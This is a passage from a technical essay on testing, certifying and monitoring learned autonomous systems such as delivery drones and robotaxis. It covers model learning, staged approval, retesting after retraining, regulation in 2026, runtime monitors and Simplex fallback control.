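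They tested the idea on standard problems, including a chain of 30 states. In the chain, one action usually moves the system forward and occasionally sends it back to the start, while another usually sends it back and occasionally moves it forward. After 100 to 100,000 runs, the researchers swapped the effects of the two actions, so the best action became the worst. Two rival methods were given similar caps, but only the researchers' own method, which updates ranges, found the best policy both before and after the swap. It adapted faster with a lower cap. In experiments without a change, policies based on single best estimates often performed worse than the learned model had predicted, while methods based on ranges usually made cautious predictions.

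The method requires engineers to know in advance which transitions between states are possible. They can use it to find that a drone loses its link more often, but not that a retrained drone has begun to hover over pavements if the model has no transition to that behaviour.

Schnitzer and colleagues get narrower estimates from the same data by using the fact that the same parameters appear in many parts of a model. In one of their test problems, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable satellite channels, and its position determines how much it depends on each. A standard method estimates a separate range for each distinct probability, while theirs uses every observation to narrow down the few unknown channel reliabilities. The largest version of the problem has 1.7 million states. After 100,000 simulated runs, the standard method could only place the best policy's success rate between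 0% and 88%. The new method narrowed this to between 60% and 64%, with 6% more computing time. The gain depends on knowing how the parameters enter the model. If the drone's operator wrongly assumed that link losses and robots were unrelated, the same method would produce a narrow range around the wrong risk.

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, combines data from several sample environments into one guarantee for a new, untested environment. A drone operator could use this to go from 30 suburbs to a 31st, as long as all of them come from the same population, but not to go from suburbs to a city.

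### Learning a model by questioning the system

The methods so far improve a model that engineers have already drawn. For software that switches between modes, such as the drone's lost-link routine, an algorithm can build the model instead. Dana Angluin's L\* learns a state diagram by feeding sequences of inputs to a system and observing how it responds.

Suppose engineers run the drone's real software on a bench with a simulated radio, using two inputs, "link drops" and "link returns". After each sequence of inputs, they check whether the drone would be in the air.

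1. With no inputs, the drone is in the air. After a drop, it is on the ground. There are therefore at least two states.
2. L\* tries each input from each state. A drop followed by a return puts the drone back in the air, and a repeated drop signal leaves it on the ground. Nothing new appears, so L\* draws a diagram with two states, "flying" and "landed".
3. L\* asks whether the diagram is correct. Suppose the software contains a rule that keeps the drone down after its third lost link. Three drops, each followed by a return, leave the real drone on the ground, while the diagram predicts that it is flying.
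4. L\* uses this counterexample to look for sequences that it had wrongly treated as equivalent. It ends with six states, which keep count of the lost links.

In step 3, somebody has to know whether the diagram is correct. In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) gave a computer-checked proof of exactly what the algorithm needs from whoever answers. If every counterexample is genuine, L\* always finishes, and its diagram is never larger than the smallest correct one. For the diagram to be correct, the person or program answering must also never approve a wrong one. Nobody can promise that for a real drone, so engineers run many tests and accept the diagram if they find no difference between it and the drone's behaviour. If no test includes three lost links, they will accept the two-state diagram.

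*Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) combines this kind of learning with model checking to test whether a system with an unknown internal structure has a required property. As soon as the engineers have a rough diagram, a model checker searches it for a violation of the requirement. If it finds a sequence in which the drone takes off without a link, the engineers run that sequence on the real software. If the drone takes off, the system has a fault. If it stays down, the diagram is wrong, and the learning algorithm corrects it. When the diagram contains no violation, the engineers test it against the software and use any difference to improve it.

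Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, tested black-box checking on 77 benchmarks from communication software and industrial controllers. Where the whole diagram could be learned, checking every rough version found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed to learn it fully first. For 30 controllers based on those of the chip-machine maker ASML, many of them too large to learn fully within the time allowed, the method still found 94% of the violations. One of these controllers has 3,966 states, but diagrams averaging 29 states were enough to show that it broke 5 of its 17 requirements. On a smaller set of systems, Pellen and colleagues also generated tests from the requirements without learning a diagram. Those tests exposed only about 70% of the violations that black-box checking found every time.

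A very incomplete model can therefore be good at finding faults, because engineers confirm each one on the system itself, but it does not justify claiming that the system has no faults. The benchmark systems were also easier to model than a drone. The researchers ran simulations built from diagrams that others had learned earlier, and each system always responded the same way to the same inputs. A camera network in changing light has no short list of inputs, and its responses are not repeatable. Versions of L\* exist for systems that involve chance, but Suilen and colleagues point out that these versions estimate each probability as a single value, without a range, and make strong assumptions about structure.

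### Correcting a physics simulator

Engineers correct a simulator of the drone's motion in much the same way, starting with its parameters. They set the simulator to the drone's measured state at one moment in a recorded flight, apply the same commands and compare the predicted next state with the real one. They then adjust quantities such as drag, mass and motor delay to minimise the total error over many such steps.

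Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone drifts 1 metre sideways while it lands in a crosswind, and the real drone drifts 1.6 metres. A higher drag value might remove the error in open streets. If the drone still lands 0.8 metres further from tall buildings than predicted, no single drag value will fit both places, and the simulator needs something new. Engineers can add an equation for wind near walls, or train a small neural network to predict the remaining error:

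next state = physics(state, command) + learned correction(state, command)

The quadrotor that Ren and colleagues built in 2026 uses real data to correct its equations of flight. Its rapid gain in speed is good evidence that a small amount of such data can make a model accurate enough to fly with. This evidence applies mainly to conditions close to those the drone had just flown in, because the software kept retraining the controller from the latest measured state. The result does not show that the correction would hold in rain or with a heavy parcel.

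A less demanding method leaves the simulator's physics unchanged and corrects only its final score, as Luo and colleagues did for their four-legged robot. This improves an estimate of average performance, but it doesn't show engineers what is wrong with the simulator.

Fitting can also produce a model that predicts the right motion from the wrong parameter values. In flights without a parcel, a heavier drone with stronger motors accelerates almost exactly like a lighter one with weaker motors. The engineers could get both the mass and the motor strength wrong and still match every flight until the drone carried a load. They should therefore choose flights that distinguish the parameters, such as flights with several loads, and keep some flights out of the fitting to check the result.

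### Deciding when to stop

Bakirtzis and colleagues expect the cycle of testing and revision to produce an accurate model in the long run. They write that feedback among stakeholders makes clear when testing is sufficient, and that the system's safety is ensured "once testing and modeling agree". They don't define agreement or give a rule for stopping.

It is not enough for test results to match the model's predictions, because both can show that a system is dangerous. The revised suburban model predicts about 60 lost links in the next 300 deliveries, six of them over a robot. If that happens, the results will match the model, but the drone will have had twice as many incidents as the limit allows. The article probably means that the model and the tests must both show that the system meets its requirements.

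Even that kind of agreement is weak evidence if the test was unlikely to produce any other result. In the suburb's first 400 crossings, the drone lost its link eight times. Finding no robot under the drone at any of those eight losses would have agreed with the assumption that *q* is 2%, but it would also have been unsurprising if *q* were 10%. Before testing, engineers should calculate how likely the test is to reveal an error big enough to matter. If *q* at the moment of a loss is 10%, the operator needs 29 lost links, or about 145 deliveries, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one robot.

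Agreement can also come from overfitting, which means adjusting a model so closely to past results that it reproduces their chance variations. Suppose the operator gives each of the ten suburban blocks its own *p* and sets it to the rate observed there. With 40 crossings per block and a true *p* of 2%, four or five blocks will probably have no losses. The model will match the record perfectly and predict that the drone can never lose its link in those blocks. To detect overfitting, engineers can write down the model's predictions before the next flights and judge it only on those flights. Once they use the new results to revise the model, they can no longer use those results to test it.

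Even if every round of revision uses a fresh test, each extra round gives a wrong model another chance to pass. If that chance is 5% per round, the chance that a wrong model passes at least once in ten rounds is about 40%. The operator can keep the overall risk at about 5% by setting a maximum of ten rounds in advance and making each test strict enough that a wrong model passes only 0.5% of the time. Keeping a record of every round, including the failures, lets an outside assessor check that the operator followed this plan.

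The operator therefore needs more than agreement between the model and the test results to justify ending revisions for a particular use. Three conditions have to hold: the model, frozen beforehand, has predicted new flights in that context to within a stated tolerance; those flights would probably have exposed a dangerous error; and the upper end of the predicted risk is within the limit. These conditions don't protect against something that neither the model nor the tests include, so the operator still has to choose some flights without using the model.

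The agreement will also stop holding at some point, even if nobody knows in advance when. The robots' owner may move their waiting places, a new building may block the signal, or retraining may change how the drone flies, which calls for new tests. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the stated assumptions about a learned component under version control, so that they change along with the component, its training data and the conditions of use. This record also helps engineers decide which results are out of date. A new building makes the old link data unreliable but may not affect the records of where robots wait, while a change in the robots' habits does the opposite. Discarding all the results after each change would be simpler but would waste those that still hold.

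## Approving a use, and approving the system again after it learns

The ten-block drone's operator can't yet approve it for the city or the suburb, because its predicted risk is over the limit in both. Suppose the robots' owner moves their waiting places away from the suburb's weak-signal spots, and new measurements show that *q* is 2% at the moment of a loss. With *p* also at 2%, the model predicts 0.4 incidents per 100 deliveries, which is below the limit of 1.

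The operator could then approve version 3 of the drone for one narrow use, delivering parcels over this suburb in daylight and in winds below 8 metres per second, while the robots wait elsewhere. Night flights and city flights would each need separate approval. Fisher, Collins and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that certification establishes only that a system legally counts as "safe enough".

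London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, explain why an approval has to name the context. Regulators can test brakes against a fixed standard because engineers know the conditions in which brakes work. With ordinary cruise control, the driver decides whether the road is suitable. An autonomous vehicle has to recognise its situation, and nobody can list every situation in advance. London and Danks therefore treat the hardware, the software and the stated limits on use as one unit, called an ensemble. If one truck carries parcels between an airport and a few depots, and an identical truck delivers to any address in a city, the two belong to different ensembles and need separate approvals.

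### Three stages of testing

London and Danks proposed three stages of testing for road vehicles. Bakirtzis and colleagues, including Danks, extended these stages to autonomous systems in general.

Early-phase testing happens in a laboratory, a simulator or another closely controlled setting. Engineers check that the modules together produce the intended behaviour, and they build the first models. For the drone, they might run its software on a grid of streets and look for places where it gets stuck. London and Danks add that developers should explore possible contexts by experiment, because they will not think of every context themselves. Even a truck with a few fixed destinations will encounter closed roads, so its developers must either teach it to handle detours or restrict where it may go.

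In transitional testing, the system operates in real surroundings while people keep close control of it. Testers want to find the contexts in which it fails and learn how much its surroundings vary, so they start with easy conditions and seek out harder ones. The drone could fly over an industrial park with little public traffic, first on calm mornings and later among steel buildings that weaken the signal. London and Danks consider a claim such as "two million miles without an accident" relatively uninformative at this stage, because it leaves out where and in what conditions the vehicle drove.

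Confirmatory testing takes place in ordinary service, under close monitoring but with no restrictions beyond those in the approval. Its goals are to measure reliability and to find out whether the system's definition of success matches its users', which often becomes clear only when untrained people use the system. For example, a drone might set a parcel down exactly on target but in the middle of a driveway, where the next car will crush it. London and Danks propose that trained engineers supervise at first and investigate the cause of each intervention. Bakirtzis and colleagues expect monitoring to decrease as experience grows.

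A system can move between these stages in either direction. If customers complain that the drone leaves parcels in bad places, the operator may only need to change the definition of success and repeat some early tests. If the drone drifts towards buildings in a crosswind, engineers need to suspend deliveries in windy weather while they correct the simulator and check the correction in flight. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) describes approvals that also grow gradually, for example from rural daylight flights to night flights or populated areas. Overseers could also narrow or revoke an approval if performance fell or a new risk appeared.

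The 2024 paper says the method needs clear thresholds, but none of these papers gives a numerical threshold for moving a system forward or back. This is a serious gap, because a company with a finished product will press to move forward. The operator can fill it by setting limits before the flights. The drone advances if the upper end of its predicted risk is within the limit and randomly chosen flights have revealed no unexplained behaviour. It goes back if something happens that the model rules out, or if the number of lost links falls outside the predicted range. The 2024 paper warns that without good predictive models, dynamic certification could turn into a checklist for "deploy and monitor", which it calls a recipe for repeated failures.

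### How far the comparison with drugs holds

London and Danks modelled their stages on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. A drug company tests a new drug on small groups under close supervision, then on larger ones, and keeps watching for side effects after approval. In both fields, people introduce something new into complicated, changing surroundings without knowing everything that affects whether it works.

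They want a regulator for autonomous vehicles with similar powers. It could block sales until a developer met safety benchmarks, monitor vehicles after approval and order modifications. It could compel developers to disclose all their data, while keeping trade secrets confidential. They accept that this would slow some development. They expect political resistance, because a few companies would bear the costs while the benefits would be spread across the public.

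The comparison with drug approval is weakest on change after approval. A tablet contains the same molecule years after its trials, so evidence about it keeps accumulating, whereas a retrained driving network is more like a new molecule. London and Danks therefore call for a new evaluation whenever any part of an ensemble changes. They don't specify how large that evaluation should be, and a company that releases software every six weeks could hardly repeat all three stages each time. For learned software in medical devices, the FDA uses a separate scheme that lets manufacturers plan changes in advance.

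A software update can also spread harm faster than a new drug, because it can put the same fault into thousands of cars overnight, whereas doctors prescribe a drug gradually and patients respond to it differently. The operator can usually restore the old software just as quickly, but nobody can undo a dose that a patient has already taken.

Consent is a harder problem. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take part and may benefit from the treatment, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of a robotaxi has not agreed to be part of a test. London and Danks call this a legitimate concern, but answer that some learning on public roads is unavoidable and that their regulator could adjust or stop the "experiment" on the public's behalf. That is a good argument for oversight, but the public still has not consented. If road testing is unavoidable, developers have a stronger duty to move whatever they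 can into simulators and closed tracks, and to expose few people to each new version at first.

### Why retraining can break what worked

A neural network uses many of the same weights for different skills, so training that improves one skill can damage another. Training also aims to reduce the average error on the training data. If the new data include many streets in rain and few in low winter sun, the network may improve in rain, get worse in glare and still score better overall.

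Engineers need to compare a retrained perception network with the old one image by image as well as in total, because the retrained network can make fewer mistakes overall and still make new ones. Suppose the old network misses 100 robots in 10,000 test images and the retrained one misses 80. The retrained network may have corrected 60 of the old mistakes and made 40 new ones. If those 40 images all show robots in shadow, the drone has become more dangerous on shady streets.

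Improving one component can even make the whole system less safe, because other components may have adapted to its faults. Suppose the old network always reports robots as half a metre closer than they are, and the planner keeps the drone 2 metres from the reported position, so the real clearance is at least 2.5 metres. A more accurate network would cut that to 2 metres, with no change to the planner.

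Wang and colleagues note that a controller trained on a world model's predictions can retain that model's biases after it stops using the model. For example, if engineers discover that their simulator underestimates wind near walls, correcting it will not correct the controllers already trained in it.

### Retesting a learned change

Bakirtzis and colleagues and London and Danks explain when to test again but not how to retest a retrained version step by step. Combining their approach with ordinary software practice gives a workable procedure:

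1. Record what changed and what the change should improve.
2. Find the assumptions and evidence that depended on the changed part.
3. Rerun a fixed set of regression tests, which check that the system can still do what it did before.
4. Search for failures that the old version did not have.
5. Run the new version without authority, then on a few units.
6. Widen its use or revert to the old version.

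The record in step 1 should cover the training data and training settings as well as the code, because the same code trained on different data can behave differently. In step 2, engineers use the list of assumptions from the model. For the drone, the result might look like this:

| Retrained part | Evidence that probably still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel release | *p*, *q* and the flight records | Tests of releasing parcels |
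| Landing routine | *p* | *q* at the moment of a loss, and landing tests |
| Flight controller | Records of where robots wait | *p*, and the matched flights that check the simulator |
| Route planner | Bench tests of the lost-link routine | *p*, *q* and their independence on the new routes |

A new landing routine probably won't affect the radio, but engineers have to confirm that the two don't share a component.

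The regression tests should cover every serious failure the system has had and a broad sample of ordinary cases. Engineers should run them on the versions from before and after the learning, because some tests will fail by chance even when nothing has got worse. Some tests should stay out of the training data, or the network may learn to pass them without learning the skill they are meant to measure.

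Fixed tests can't reveal a new kind of failure, so step 4 uses the search methods described earlier, starting where the old and new versions behave most differently. Engineers should also search around the repaired fault, because a repair that works in the recorded incident may fail when the same problem takes a slightly different form, as Waymo found with some of its repairs.

In what engineers often call shadow mode, the new version receives live sensor data and makes decisions, but the old version controls the machine. For example, when the drone loses its link and the old version lands it, the new landing routine can record where it would have landed, and a camera can show whether a robot was there. The operator learns about *q* without risking a collision. The method works badly for long sequences of decisions, because the drone never reaches the places where the new version would have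 flown it.

The new version then has to be tried in real use, and a small release limits the damage it can do. If 40 robotaxis from a fleet of 4,000 ran the new version and each drove 200 miles a day, together they would cover 8,000 miles a day. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 miles would very probably appear within four days. At the injury rate of human drivers, however, the 40 cars would injure somebody only about once in 160 days. A small release is therefore good for catching frequent faults, but injuries are too rare for it to show that the new version is as safe as the one it replaces.

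The operator should decide in advance which results will stop the release, and keep the old version ready to install. Reverting is safe only if the old version still suits its surroundings. If the company retrained its cars because a city had changed its road markings, the old version may now be more dangerous than the new one.

### The ten-block drone after retraining

Suppose the operator retrains the drone's flight controller every week to compensate for wear in its motors. After retraining, the drone may tilt differently in flight, which would change the direction of its antenna and might change *p*. The landing routine, the route and the robots' behaviour stay the same, so the operator keeps *q* at 2% and needs to show only that *p* is still no more than 5%.

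If *p* were exactly 5%, the probability that a drone crosses *n* blocks without losing its link would be 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at 59 crossings, which the drone can make in six deliveries. Without the model, the operator would need 299 deliveries without an incident.

Most good drones would fail this test, though. A drone with *p* at 2% would complete 59 crossings without a loss only about 30% of the time. The operator can make a good drone more likely to pass by allowing a few losses and flying more crossings. Each test in the table has at most a 5% chance of passing a drone whose *p* is above the limit.

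| Losses allowed | Crossings | Deliveries | Chance that a drone with *p* = 2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 6 | 30% |
| 2 | 124 | 13 | 55% |
| 5 | 208 | 21 | 76% |
| 9 | 311 | 32 | 90% |

The operator has to choose one row before flying, and can't simply repeat the shortest test until the drone passes.

The test without a model has the same weakness. The drone with *p* at 2% has 0.4 incidents per 100 deliveries, and it would complete 299 deliveries without an incident only about 30% of the time. To raise its chance of passing to 90%, the test would have to allow nine incidents in 1,568 deliveries. With the model, 32 deliveries give the same chance. At 40 deliveries a day, that takes less than a day of each week. The test without a model would take more than five weeks, and the operator would have retrained the drone several times by then.

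The saving depends on knowing *q*. To show with 95% confidence that *q* at the moment of a loss is no more than 2%, the operator would need 149 lost links in a row with no robot underneath. With *p* at 2%, that takes about 745 deliveries, more than the 299 in the simple test. The model saves work later because the operator can reuse this evidence for every version that lands in the same way and in the same places. If retraining alters the landing routine, the operator has to collect much of the evidence again.

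It also depends on lost links being unrelated to where the robots are. If the robots drifted back to the weak-signal spots and *q* during a lost link rose to 10%, a drone with *p* just under 5% would have almost 5 incidents per 100 deliveries, and the 59-crossing test would not detect the problem. A downward-facing camera on the test flights would give some warning.

These short tests also do little to reveal new behaviour, so the operator still needs the random flights, the shadow runs and the small release. The old version's record can add some confidence, but only as far as the operator can justify believing that retraining did no harm.

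### Learned pilots in a fighter aircraft

The US Air Force's X-62A is an F-16 fighter modified so that experimental software can fly it. Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used the aircraft to test software pilots that had learned dogfighting by trial and error in simulators. DARPA reported in 2024 that its teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

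The teams tested new software in simulation, flew it, compared the results and revised the software for the next flight. DARPA acknowledged that the first flights differed in some ways from the simulations. The exercises grew harder in stages, from defensive manoeuvres to attacks, and then to nose-to-nose passes in which the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch off the software, and DARPA said they never needed to do so during the dogfights.

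The programme is good evidence that a skilled team can revise learned software quickly and still fly it in demanding conditions. It also supports moving in stages, since flying the real aircraft revealed differences that had not appeared in the simulators. But the teams had protections that a delivery drone above a street lacks: a cleared test range, expert pilots who had agreed to take part and a person ready to take over.

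The flights provide much weaker evidence about the failure rate. Even if all 21 had gone perfectly with unchanged software, they would have been compatible with a failure rate of about one flight in eight. The software kept changing, so no version flew all 21. DARPA published neither the results of the dogfights nor an estimate of how often the learned pilots would need rescuing, so outsiders can't judge how closely the simulators predicted either.

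### Rules for learned changes in late 2026

The FDA has the most developed scheme for approving changes in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the maker of a medical device to submit a predetermined change control plan. For machine-learning software, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will retrain and test each version, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release versions that meet the plan's criteria without a new application. A change outside the plan may need a new review. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

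For example, a plan for software that finds tumours in scans might permit retraining on images from new scanners if the software still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a protected test set. It would not permit the software to start diagnosing heart disease. The FDA scheme applies only to medical devices, but the drone's operator could use the same structure, with a limit on *p*, a fixed set of landing tests and no change of context.

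Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act uses a similar idea. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn in use, a change is not substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The article gives no method for showing that an actual change stayed within what the provider specified.

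The Act took effect in August 2024, but its original timetable delayed the duties for high-risk systems until August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so whether Article 43(4) already binds a provider depends on the outcome of that proposal. The article does not apply directly to robotaxis or delivery drones, because EU lawmakers left road vehicles and unmanned aircraft mainly to separate safety laws.

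The EU already has rules for approving automated driving systems in road vehicles. The version dated 24 March 2026 on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, includes criteria for assessing simulator results and specifies which data manufacturers must report to the authorities from vehicles in use.

The first global rules for driverless vehicles date from 24 June 2026, when a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted common safety requirements and a shared way of validating the vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) says they take effect in January 2027. The legal position is more complicated because the forum approved two documents under separate treaties.

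UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July. The draft will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it is still pending in December 2026.

The other document is a global technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists as No. 26. It has no direct effect on manufacturers. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each country in the treaty is expected to start bringing some or all of it into national law, or explain why it can't. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States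 have endorsed the regulation.

Both documents cover road vehicles only. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the draft that a UN working party approved in January. The draft requires a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must maintain an audited safety management system throughout the vehicle's life, carry out credible tests and present a safety case. They must also monitor vehicles in service, report on their performance and install equipment that records driving data. Session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that the drafters relied on these measures more than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria.

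The law comes close to requiring that modelling and testing be done together. Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that their simulators are credible. rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* adds that manufacturers must explain any difference between simulated and real results, and that the quality of simulation they need depends on the risk. rFpro sells simulators, so it benefits from a demanding reading of the rules.

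The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and other companies in the industry, supported adoption but criticised the January draft. It objected that the section on simulators was too detailed, even covering the qualifications of individual staff, yet set no benchmark for when validation was sufficient. The second complaint is well founded, because an authority could receive a thorough comparison of simulation and reality without any agreed rule for deciding whether the difference was small enough. Manufacturers could help by stating before the tests how large a difference they would accept and explaining how an error of that size would affect the risk.

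The Alliance also thought the duty to report incidents was too broad. It said that getting a bandage at a pharmacy might count as seeking medical attention, and that a minor collision can damage a sensor and leave an otherwise sound vehicle needing a tow. The companies have an interest in reporting less, but many trivial reports could make serious ones harder to find. Regulators could keep the broad definition and ask for only a few details about minor incidents.

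The Alliance was also unsure how the draft would handle a change to a vehicle's approved operating conditions after certification. Retraining raises the related question of how many miles or simulated runs the new version needs. UN Regulation No. 156 already requires manufacturers to check whether a software update affects an approved system. That helps an authority learn when to review the system again, but it doesn't determine how much testing to require.

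In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which must be objective and measurable. The Alliance argues that audits of a company's internal processes don't fit this system, and that manufacturers could not meet a flat rule that vehicles "shall not cause collisions". The United States may therefore adopt only parts of the global regulation, even after endorsing it.

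### Freezing, bounding or allowing learning

Freezing the learned components makes approval simplest, because engineers test the same software that runs in service. But a frozen controller can't adapt when a motor weakens, so an operator may have to choose between frequent retraining and declining performance.

Designers can instead limit what the system may learn. Suppose the drone can adjust its cruising height between 40 and 60 metres to find a better signal. The operator would test several heights in that range and approve the drone only if the highest plausible *p* was below 5%. The drone could then adapt without a new approval for each adjustment. The operator also has to check side effects, since a drone descending from 60 metres gives a robot more time to move underneath it. Neural-Fly limits learning in a similar way by adjusting only a few coefficients in flight. The method works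 well when engineers can explore everything the system could learn, which is possible for one height or a few coefficients but not for all the weights in a large network.

If the whole network can learn in use, an approval would have to cover the learning process, as the FAA concluded, and whatever prevents it from causing harm. Fisher and colleagues propose that a system carry two models on board, one of how its parts should behave and one of the limits within which its regulators certified it. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the system can detect the fault and switch to other sensors or alert its operator. They call this self-certification, though they don't expect the system to approve itself again once it has left its limits.

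The proposal is most useful for measurable changes. A system can easily check its speed, height or sensor rate, but it has no similar way to check whether its network can no longer recognise people in shadow. For now, a robotaxi or delivery drone that shares streets with the public should keep its large networks frozen between tested versions and adapt in use only through a few bounded settings. An operator can first try freer learning in shadow mode, where the network learns from real streets while a tested version controls the vehicle.

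## Watching the system in service and repairing it

Version 3 of the ten-block drone is now in service. It is approved for one suburb, in daylight and in winds below 8 metres per second, while the ground robots wait away from the weak-signal spots. Any of these conditions can change, and so can the probabilities in the model.

To turn an assumption into a monitor, engineers look for something measurable that would differ if the assumption were false. They decide in advance which readings will trigger which responses.

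| Assumption | What to measure | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wind is below 8 metres per second | How hard the motors work to hold position | Turn back, or wait on the ground |
| *p* is about 2% | Lost links per day | Stop deliveries and measure *p* again |
| Robots stay away from the weak-signal spots | Camera pictures of those spots on every flight | Fly around the spots |
| The drone lands directly below | Distance between where the link failed and where the drone landed | Send the landing routine back to testing |
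| The drone lands only when it loses its link | Landings with a working link | Ground this version and revise the model |

The drone can check the wind on board within seconds, but a change in a probability shows up only over many flights. At 40 deliveries a day, the drone crosses 400 blocks and, with *p* at 2%, should lose its link about 8 times. If the operator investigates every day with 17 or more losses, there will be a false alarm about once in 300 days. If *p* jumps to 5%, the chance of an alarm is almost 80% each day. Lowering the threshold to 12 would raise that chance to 98%, but would cause a false alarm about every nine days when *p* is still 2%.

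These monitors cover only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. None of them would notice a retrained drone hovering low over pavements.

### Checks derived from a verified model

Engineers who write monitors by hand may check something slightly different from what they proved. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, avoids this by deriving the checks from the model itself. Once the engineers have proved that the modelled system is safe, ModelPlex turns the model into arithmetic conditions on the readings before and after each control step, and produces a proof that the conditions are correct. While the conditions hold, the real system is doing something the model allows, so the safety proof applies to it.

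A car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. In its model, the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, accelerate at up to 2, and change its decision ten times a second. If it accelerates for a tenth of a second, it covers 2.0 metres, reaches 20.2 metres per second and then needs 25.5 metres to stop. One check therefore allows the car to accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 27.5 metres away. Another check, on the road, is that each tenth of a second of full braking should reduce the speed by at least 0.8 metres per second.

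This suits learned components because the first check tests only the decision, not how the network produced it. Engineers can retrain the network without changing the check or the proof.

But the second check may come too late. On a wet road that halves the braking, the speed falls by only 0.4 metres per second in the first tenth of a second, and the monitor correctly reports that the model is wrong. But the car needs 50 metres to stop, as in the earlier example. If it began braking 27.5 metres from the obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at about 13 metres per second. To prevent this, either the car has to measure the road's grip before it needs to brake hard, or its designers have to assume a wet road from the start.

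The checks also rely on the car's own sensors. If the perception network doesn't detect the obstacle, the measured distance is wrong and both checks pass.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Nobody can write an equation for what a perception network should detect, so engineers can't derive a check for it in the same way. They can at least test the assumption that its inputs resemble its training data, using software called an out-of-distribution detector. Some detectors use the network's confidence, and others measure how far the network's internal representation of an image is from its representations of the training images.

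*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to explain three reasons why a network may fail. A car built for Europe may encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside the conditions its designers intended. It may encounter a European sign so rare that the training data contained only a few examples. Or the training data may have covered the sign well enough, but the engineers' training settings left the network unable to recognise it. A detector that compares images with the training data is most likely to flag the Chinese sign. It could easily miss the third failure, because the image looks just like the training data.

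Unfamiliar inputs can also come from the machine itself. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred cameras and sensor mountings that wear out and vibrate. A detector may therefore reveal a hardware fault as well as a change in the street.

Every detector misses some unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on some ordinary ones. Making it more sensitive reduces the misses but adds false alarms. Suppose 1 delivery in 200 meets something the drone's network has never seen, such as a carnival float, and the detector raises the alarm on 90% of those deliveries and on 5% of the others.

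| In 10,000 deliveries | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Something unfamiliar | 45 | 5 |
| Nothing unfamiliar | 498 | 9,452 |

The detector catches 9 in 10 unfamiliar deliveries, but only about 1 in 12 of its alarms is genuine. Staff who check the alarms may therefore soon start to dismiss them.

An error rate measured on single images can make a detector look much better than it will be in flight. A camera that takes 10 pictures a second produces 6,000 in a ten-minute delivery, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 pictures means about six false alarms per delivery. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the system responds, but this delays the response. Successive pictures are also nearly identical and tend to cause the same error, so this requirement prevents fewer false alarms than it would if the errors were independent.

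The rate of misses is harder to measure than the rate of false alarms. The operator can estimate false alarms from ordinary flights, but can estimate misses only by testing the detector on unfamiliar things that the engineers thought to collect. A detector that flags 90% of the floats, cranes and kites they collected may do much worse on whatever they left out.

Detection is only useful if it leads to action, so Hodge and colleagues want developers to prepare an update strategy alongside the monitors. The strategy should define what to do immediately after an alert, how to judge the alert's importance and how to fix the cause.

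### Handing over to a simpler controller

A Simplex arrangement responds to danger by immediately handing control to simpler software. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a running system. Zheng and colleagues include it in their plan for vehicles that use large general-purpose networks. A learned controller normally drives while a monitor watches it. If the monitor detects danger, it switches to a controller that performs less well but is small enough to verify.

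The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. For the car approaching an obstacle, the 27.5-metre check could serve as the switching rule. The learned controller would operate without restriction beyond that distance, and the simple controller would take over and brake once the car came closer. Adding a margin for error makes the car safer but restricts the learned controller more. Zheng and colleagues would use test results to set these thresholds.

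Simplex also requires a safe action to fall back on. A car on a quiet street can usually stop, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous. The ten-block drone's problem is worse, because it falls back on landing, which causes every incident in its model. If the drone landed after each of the 498 false alarms in the table, and 2% of landings hit a robot, the false alarms would cause about 10 collisions in 10,000 deliveries. That would raise the predicted rate from 0.4 to 0.5 incidents per 100 deliveries. If the detector gave false alarms on 30% of deliveries, the rate would reach the limit of 1. A flat roof would be a much better place to land, if the drone can reach one without its radio link.

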